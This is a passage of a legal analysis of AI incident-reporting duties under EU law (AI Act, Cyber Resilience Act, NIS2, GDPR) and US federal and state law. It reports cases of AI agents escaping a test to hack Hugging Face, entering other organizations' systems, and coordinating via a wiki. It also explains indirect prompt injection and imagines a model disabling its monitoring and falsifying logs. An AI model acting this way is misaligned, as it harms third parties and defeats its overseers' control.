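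Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when it learned that its models were involved.

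Legal commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover it, since nobody died or was injured, critical infrastructure kept running, and there was no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is more clearly reportable under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, because an attack on another company's live systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach.

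It is also unclear whether the Act's exemption for research and testing applies, because the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this interpretation. MLex (2026) reports that the incidents have led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act needs updating to cover models still in testing.

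Anthropic's notification concerned three organizations whose systems its Claude models had entered during cybersecurity tests. The company found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, Hardwareluxx reports. The officials said only that Anthropic had informed them, so it may not have filed a formal serious incident report. If it did, the Code would allow it to cover several similar incidents in one set of reports, provided it met the deadlines for the first incident.

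News outlets contradict one another about a third case. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to leave messages for one another. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

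The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and several other outlets reported in September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the episode. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI did not report it. The Commission spokesperson's remarks, quoted by ABC Color, may explain the conflict. He confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he did not specify which incident it was about and declined to say when it had arrived.

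If OpenAI did report the wiki episode, it probably went further than the Act requires. Hennis finds it hard to match the episode to any of the four harms. He suggests OpenAI may have filed anyway because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because the company had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more.

In a fourth case, independent researchers found that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. But if the attempt failed and harmed nobody, OpenAI probably did not have to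 report it under the Act's definition.

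## When does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to an AI developer?

The text of the AI Act requires a developer to report an incident only after someone has suffered serious harm. The Cyber Resilience Act can require a report sooner. Its Article 14 requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product, even if the attack did little damage. This duty took effect on September 11, 2026, while most of the Act's other duties start on December 11, 2027. But the Act regulates products, and much of what AI developers sell is access to a model on their own servers, so it is often unclear whether the duty applies to them.

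### What manufacturers must report

A manufacturer is anyone who supplies a product commercially under their own name or trademark, wherever they are based and whoever built it. Manufacturers must report severe incidents as well as actively exploited vulnerabilities. Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or its users' systems. A developer would probably have to report an intrusion into the servers on which it builds its app if the intruder could have added malicious code to the next release, even if that release turned out to be clean.

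| Report | Contents | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | That a reportable event has occurred, and where in the EU the product is available | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Notification | A description of the event and the measures taken or planned | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | A complete account | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

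The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. For ordinary software, that is usually a patch, but for a model flaw the developer may have only a filter that blocks some attacks. Such a filter probably starts the 14 days, since the Act accepts measures that mitigate a flaw without correcting it.

On July 27, 2026, the Commission published guidance on the Act (C(2026) 5252). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Lewis Silkin nevertheless expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow the guidance.

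One of the main points the new CRA guidance clarifies is when a manufacturer "becomes aware" of an actively exploited vulnerability. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, this happens when an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must make this assessment without delay. Schutzwerk also cites an example from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. If someone publishes a working exploit but nobody has observed an attack with it, the vulnerability is not actively exploited.

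The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. It is not retroactive, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer does not have to report an attack it knew of before September 11, 2026, but it must report attacks it learns of later, even if the flaw is old.

Manufacturers must also inform affected users, depending on the risk. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order a product off the market, which Addleshaw Goddard suggests may matter more than the fine.

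### The Single Reporting Platform

Manufacturers file each report once, on the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, which passes it to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available.

According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer normally has to report to the CSIRT in the EU country where it makes most of its decisions about product cybersecurity. If that country cannot be determined, the company reports to the CSIRT in the EU country where it has its largest office by number of employees. This rule would probably apply to an American developer that has European offices but makes its security decisions in California. For a company with no main establishment in the EU, the country is determined by the location of its authorised representative, then its importer, then its distributor, and finally most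 of its users. A report sent to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, and the company would then have to file it again.

In "particularly exceptional circumstances", the receiving CSIRT may delay passing the report on, or withhold it, on cybersecurity grounds, and the manufacturer can ask it to do so. If the manufacturer indicates in the 72-hour notification that one of the conditions in Article 16(2) applies, ENISA also initially receives only part of the information. The European Commission adopted more detailed rules for these delays on December 11, 2025. The rules matter because a report may describe an unpatched flaw.

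The platform opened on schedule on September 11, and ENISA released an upgraded version on November 4. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page does not give the number of reports received. ENISA's first trend report is not due until September 2028, so there may be little public evidence before then of how well the system works or whether AI companies use it.

As of October 15, the reporting platform worked only in English, and companies had to enter reports by hand because it could not receive them automatically from their own systems. It also did not accept voluntary reports, although Article 15 of the Act provides for them. A researcher who found attackers exploiting a flaw in an AI app therefore had to contact a national CSIRT directly.

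The platform also miscalculated the deadline for the 72-hour notification, showing it as due 48 hours after the early warning. A company that sent its warning two hours after learning of an attack would therefore appear late after 50 hours instead of 72. At launch, the form for exploited vulnerabilities had no field for when the company became aware, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Companies need their own records to prove they reported on time. ENISA has since added instructions for cancelling a notification, which suggests that some companies filed reports by mistake.

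### A model on a website or behind an API

The Act covers any "software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions" that can connect to a device or network. Under the guidance, software counts as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems. It does not count as a product merely because users can access it remotely.

A chatbot that people use only in a browser therefore appears to fall outside the Act, as does a model that customers' programs can reach only by sending requests through an API. Article 14 would not require the developer of either service to report a flaw that attackers exploited.

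The Commission's position was less clear earlier in the year. Its draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) described the supply of software as making it available for "download or remote access", which, read alone, could have brought browser-only services into scope. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final version covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive, and usually excludes software that runs remotely.

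Small differences in how a developer delivers software can change whether the Act applies. A browser extension that lets a model fill in forms is a product because users install it, but a progressive web app (a website that behaves like an app) generally is not.

### An app or coding agent that calls a hosted model

A desktop chatbot or coding agent that users install is clearly a product. The harder question is whether the product includes the model, which usually runs in a data center. Under the guidance, remote processing is part of a product if it meets all three of these conditions:

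- the processing happens at a distance from the user's device or systems
- without it, the product could not perform one of its functions
- the manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under its responsibility

When a developer's own app calls its own model, all three conditions seem to be met because the model runs elsewhere, the app can do very little without it, and the same company built both. Recital 11 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) gives the closely similar example of a mobile app that needs an API or database from a service its manufacturer developed. Renting servers from a cloud company makes no difference, because the test concerns who developed the software rather than who operates the hardware.

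This is the strongest basis for applying the Act to a frontier model, but the Commission has not confirmed it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the worked cases on remote processing cover a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network, but not an AI model. The Commission has also left the relationship between the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act to possible later guidance.

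If this reading is right, the Act can cover a model when people use it through an app but not when they use it through a website. If attackers exploited a flaw only through the website, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report until someone exploits the flaw in the app, even if the same attack would work there. This argument would draw an analogy to the guidance on third-party components, which requires a report only if someone has exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product.

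The developer's other systems are mostly outside the Act. According to Orrick, the guidance excludes internal systems such as human resources systems and the pipelines that build and test software. The exclusion would probably also cover the servers on which a developer trains its models or stores unreleased weights. Article 14 may therefore not require a developer to report the theft of unreleased weights, although a signatory of the Code of Practice must report it to the AI Office.

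Advisers disagree about whether the Act covers the systems that deliver updates. Orrick understands the guidance to exclude infrastructure that distributes security updates, while Schutzwerk treats a manufacturer's own update service as part of the product. The question matters for coding agents that update themselves automatically, because an attacker who controlled the update service could send malicious code to every user. The developer would probably have to report such an attack either way, since incidents that could put malicious code into a product count as severe.

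### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run may be a manufacturer under the Act, depending partly on whether weights are software. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code", and the guidance interprets this to include source code and machine code. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads, so they are neither source code nor machine code, at least in the usual sense. The guidance does not resolve whether they are software, but a download that includes the program for running the model contains software however the definition is interpreted.

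Model files can also contain ordinary code. Researchers found that around 100 models on a large public repository ran malicious code when a user loaded them, according to the law firm CMS. It would be hard to argue that these files contained no software.

If weights are software, the Act's application also depends on whether the developer supplies them commercially. Free supply can still be commercial, because the Act covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Under recital 15, intending to make money from other services can be enough. A company that publishes weights mainly to attract customers to its paid platform might therefore be a manufacturer.

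The Act treats free and open-source software more favorably, but only if its source code is publicly available and its licence lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many open-weight models might not qualify, because some licences restrict who may use the model or for what purpose, and developers often publish the weights without the training data and code. The Commission has not explained what counts as a model's "source code".

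A developer that does qualify does not have a manufacturer's duties if it does not monetise the model. A company or foundation that gives the software sustained support may instead be an open-source software steward, with lighter duties. Orrick says a company that offers both a paid version and a free open-source version is a steward for the free one. Stewards' reporting duties begin on December 11, 2027, and stewards face no administrative fines, according to the software company noze.

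A university that releases a small model under a permissive licence and earns nothing from it is unlikely to be a manufacturer. A company that releases a model under a restrictive licence and sells access to a hosted version has a much weaker case for exemption.

### A model inside another company's product

According to CMS, a business is the manufacturer if it builds an AI model into its own product and sells that product under its own name. CMS sees little legal difference between using a commercial API and downloading an open model. This is correct as to who is responsible for the finished product, but the choice may affect which flaws the business must report.

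If the business installs open weights in a translation device, for example, the model is a component of the device. The guidance requires a report on a flaw in a third-party component only if an attacker can exploit it in the finished product and has done so. A jailbreak that people have used against the same model elsewhere would not be enough to require a report.

If the device instead sends text to another company's hosted model, that model is probably not part of the device, because the manufacturer did not develop it and recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer still has to assess the model as a dependency that affects security. CMS warns that the provider can change the model overnight and invalidate the manufacturer's security assumptions.

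A developer that sells only API access to its model may have no duty under the Act when another company uses the model in a product, even though the developer knows most about a flaw in the model. The product's manufacturer has the reporting duty but depends on the developer for information, so it needs a contract that requires the developer to tell it about attacks quickly enough to meet the 24-hour deadline.

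Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use, adds another uncertainty. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer, and CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of this. Under the guidance, whether a change is substantial depends on how it affects the product's intended purpose and cybersecurity risk, not on its technical form. Fine-tuning a model to run commands on a user's computer would probably be substantial, while fine-tuning it to use a company's preferred writing style might not be.

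### Are prompt injections and jailbreaks vulnerabilities?

Suppose a coding agent installed on someone's laptop reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and sends the user's files to the attacker, which is known as an indirect prompt injection. The agent does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. This weakness fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability, which includes a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit. The attack also seems to meet the definition of active exploitation, because the attacker had no permission from the laptop's owner and the files are no longer confidential. If so, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

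CMS also treats indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability, although it says the weakness typically arises when a manufacturer integrates the model into a product, not in the model itself. The Act's definition does not exclude weaknesses that competing products share, so it would not support a developer's objection, similar to NVIDIA's argument about CVE numbers, that all language models are susceptible to hostile prompts.

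Neither the definition nor ENISA's answers settle how to count these vulnerabilities. ENISA requires only one notification for each actively exploited vulnerability. If susceptibility to prompt injection is a single vulnerability, a developer might notify once and then update its report. If each new technique is a separate vulnerability, the developer of a popular agent could have to submit notifications constantly.

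A jailbreak fits the Act less well. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has not necessarily gained access to anyone's data or disrupted the service. One could argue that the jailbreak damages the integrity of an important function, the safeguard, but this is strained because the Act is about product security, not what people do with a model's answers. The argument is stronger if the jailbreak disables a safeguard that prevents an agent from deleting files or revealing passwords.

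The definition of active exploitation also requires that the attacker act without the system owner's permission. Jailbreaking a hosted model may meet this requirement, because the model runs on systems the developer controls and its terms of use may forbid jailbreaking. But someone who downloads open weights and removes the safeguards on their own computer owns the system, so under the Act's wording this cannot be active exploitation, however dangerous the resulting model is.

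It is also unclear how the Act treats attacks by AI agents that no one directed to attack. The Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability only if a "malicious actor" has exploited it. If an agent broke out of its test environment today, as the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face did, the maker of the software it exploited would have to decide whether an agent trying to do well on a test is a malicious actor. A cautious manufacturer would report the flaw, since a criminal could also use it.

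### What changes on December 11, 2027

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must look for vulnerabilities in their products and fix them, even if nobody has exploited them. They must also assess each product's cybersecurity risks, test it regularly, keep an inventory of its software components, and have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Products already on the market by that date are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. As of July 2026, the EU had not cited any harmonised standard for the Act, so it is still unclear how far standards will specify the details.

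Products must also be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. If susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability, this requirement could be difficult to meet for almost any AI agent. However, the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and according to the guidance, no one can eliminate cybersecurity risk. If available measures do not reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, an agent's developer might require the user's approval before the agent sends files. A warning to use the agent only on trusted websites would probably not be enough by itself.

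Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. They do not necessarily have to maintain the same model for that long, because they may fix only the latest version if users can move to it free of charge and without additional costs, such as new hardware. Ordinary testing and configuration do not count as additional costs. A business that has built its workflow around an old model might need a lot of testing, and it is unclear when that would count as an additional cost.

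The Act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities they find in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, and to share security fixes. If the company behind the translation device found a flaw in the open-weight model it had installed, it would have to tell the model's developer. Likewise, if a frontier developer's model found a bug in an open-source library used in the developer's own apps, the developer would have to tell the library's maintainers. The duty does not cover bugs that the model finds in software the developer does not use in its products.

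Under the guidance, manufacturers should use the maintainer's established disclosure process if there is one, particularly when publishing an unpatched flaw early would increase the risk. They do not have to report a flaw to the maintainer if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. The duty also does not apply if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions and fixes.

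### Parallel duties under NIS2 and the GDPR

Hosted models that fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act may come under NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services. NIS2 covers cloud computing services, including software that customers use online, if the provider is at least medium-sized. An AI developer that sells online access to its models could plausibly be covered.

NIS2 requires a covered company to report significant incidents, rather than vulnerabilities, to a national or sectoral authority, usually a CSIRT. Under Article 23, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report one month after that. National laws implementing the directive differ on when the deadlines start and who receives the reports. NIS2 does not require a company to report a flaw that attackers have exploited without causing a significant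 incident, so the directive only partly fills the gap for hosted models.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to breaches of personal data. The organization that decides how and why the data is used must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. If the breach poses a high risk to the people affected, the organization must also tell them.

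One attack can trigger several of these duties. If a prompt injection in a developer's app exposed users' stored conversations, the developer might have to report an exploited vulnerability to a CSIRT and ENISA, and a data breach to a data protection authority. It might also have to report a significant incident under NIS2. If it had signed the Code of Practice and the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, it would also have five days to tell the AI Office. The deadlines could start at different times because each regime has its own trigger.

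The July guidance does not remove the overlap. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in its response, *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, that cloud services that are part of a product can still face duplicate obligations under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus package. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in 2026, and it was still going through the legislative process in September. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it would let companies report through one channel under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The four laws would still have different thresholds and deadlines, but the proposal would relax the GDPR's. Organizations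 would have to notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so.

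## What binding reporting duties has the United States imposed on developers?

No U.S. federal law in force requires a company to report to the government because it builds frontier models. An executive order imposed such a duty from October 2023 to January 2025. Since then, the binding duties aimed at frontier developers have come from state laws. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to report certain serious incidents, but finding a flaw does not by itself trigger a report.

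### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing or intending to develop certain powerful models to give the government information about those models on an ongoing basis.

Because this part of the order bound private companies, it needed a basis in statute. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University identifies that statute as the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defense, including the power to survey companies about industries that matter to defense. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Lawyers disputed whether this power could support continuing reports on the safety of AI models, and no court settled the question while the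 order lasted.

The order called the models "dual-use foundation models" and defined them as broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

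Companies had to report:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It listed harmful outputs, unforeseen behavior and risks from misuse as examples of what red teams look for, so the definition clearly covered jailbreaks found in red-team tests. Until federal guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to report any tests they had run in several areas, including "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".

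The order was the closest that U.S. federal law has come to requiring reports of model flaws. It called for test results rather than an alert about each flaw, and it set no deadline for reporting a flaw after a company found it. It also did not require companies to run the tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could write exploits had no result to report.

### The quarterly reports that never began

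On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made reporting under section 4.2(a) a permanent, quarterly requirement. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a company would first notify BIS if it was training a model above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to notify BIS. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the proposal raised the network speed threshold for these clusters to 300 gigabits per second, from 100 in the order.

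BIS would then send the company questions, and the company would have to answer them within 30 days. The questions would cover the same subjects as the order and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS could presumably have used this last category to ask about a particular jailbreak even if the company had not found it through red-teaming.

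The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment, and BIS did not issue a final rule before the administration changed. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. CIO Dive reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation.

Companies reported some information in the meantime. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, and BIS ran a pilot survey that year before proposing its rule. The Act generally keeps survey answers confidential, and the department did not publish them. The public record therefore doesn't show whether any developer told the government about a specific flaw, or whether the government acted on it.

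### What the 2025 cybersecurity orders changed

Two later executive orders mention vulnerabilities in AI, but they apply only to federal agencies. Executive Order 14144 on national cybersecurity, which Biden signed on January 16, 2025, directed the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" in their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities. They were to track and report incidents and share the technical traces that attackers leave in AI systems.

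Trump kept this instruction on AI vulnerabilities in Executive Order 14306 of June 6, 2025, with a new deadline of November 1, 2025, but removed many of the requirements in Biden's order for companies that sell software to the government.

If the Defense Department discovers that attackers have compromised a model it uses, under these orders it should handle the event much as it would a compromised email server and tell other agencies what to look for. Neither order requires the model's developer to report the flaw, even if the developer knew of it first. A contract with the department could create such a duty.

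### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

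Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it

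A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

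The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Commentators disagree about who has this reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as covering large developers, while the National Law Review article and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describe it as covering all frontier developers. The statute's wording supports the broader reading. But the law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report would break the law but not face that penalty. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

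According to the text of California's code on Counsel Stack, the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for a root cause analysis that covers any circumvention of safeguards. Without such an analysis, California's officials might learn that a model contributed to a death but not which jailbreak made it possible.

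Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the reports are exempt from California's public records law, but that the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents, which may give outsiders their first systematic view of how often developers file reports.

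### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original text would put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which narrow the law and bring it closer to California's.

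The final definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, and a report must contain the same four items, which the insurance publisher IRMI reproduces. The main differences are that developers have 72 hours to report and must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says this office can write rules, so it may add detail to the duty.

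| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Companies | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; some duties only for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Similar, with enforcement against developers above the same revenue threshold |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
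| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but the practical difference may be smaller because New York's clock may start later. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the legislature finished the amendments, describes the 72 hours as starting when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the new office reads the law this way, a company that takes two weeks to decide whether a death was connected to its model could report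 to New York after 17 days and still be on time. In California, the same company might already be late, depending on when it "discovered" the incident.

A company may eventually be able to satisfy both states by meeting a federal standard. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services has a similar power. Neither office can use this power until a strict enough federal standard exists.

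### Can a flaw be reportable before it causes harm?

A developer generally does not have to tell either state about a jailbreak that nobody has used, however dangerous, or about an unexploited security hole in the servers that hold its model's weights.

Under SB 53, even the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which might not happen until months after the theft. In the earlier example of stolen weights, a signatory of the EU's Code had five days to report the theft.

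Unlike the others, the fourth type of incident on California's list requires no injury or damage. For example, if a model working as a coding assistant inside the company switches off its monitoring software and falsifies the logs, and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report it. The developer is in effect reporting a flaw in the model, although the model's behavior triggers the duty, not the discovery of a weakness. The developer would not have to report the same behavior if it occurred in a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion gives developers less reason to avoid testing for deception, but it also keeps some of the best evidence of deceptive tendencies out of the incident reports.

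Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are normally due every three months, and one might mention a flaw that no one has exploited if the developer thinks it affects the risk. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and SB 53 penalizes them for not following it. California could therefore enforce a promise in a developer's framework to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, but the law does not require developers to make that promise.

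Both states considered a broader duty. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights or any critical failure of its technical controls if either event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A jailbreak that defeated all of a model's safeguards could arguably have qualified. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined reportable incidents similarly.

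### The Hugging Face attack as a test of SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI's agent broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which rests on the narrower definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

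The state's conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four types of incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth type is less clear. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, so the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not apply. But the agent would also have had to deceive OpenAI, and escaping through an unknown software flaw is not obviously deception.

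In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack fits that description quite closely. The proposal would not cover a flaw that no model or attacker has yet exploited.

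In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He signed further AI legislation later that month. *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

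On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws, alleging that it tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims do not depend on whether OpenAI had to report the attack, so a developer can face a lawsuit over an incident that the state's AI safety law did not require it to disclose.

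### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national standard. Under the U.S. Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. A president usually cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone.

In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its most relevant part for incident reporting is an instruction to the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state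 laws. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, does not mention such a standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. The task force can argue, among other things, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The second argument is hard to make against SB 53's reporting duty because no federal rule covers the same subject. As Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out, creating the task force does not by itself displace any state law or change what companies must do. Developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

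The administration's main court case so far concerned a different type of law. In April 2026, xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling discrimination (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). That argument has no obvious application to incident reports, but two of xAI's own arguments might apply better. The company argued that requiring it to disclose information was compelled speech, and it objected to a state regulating conduct beyond its borders. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent on either point.

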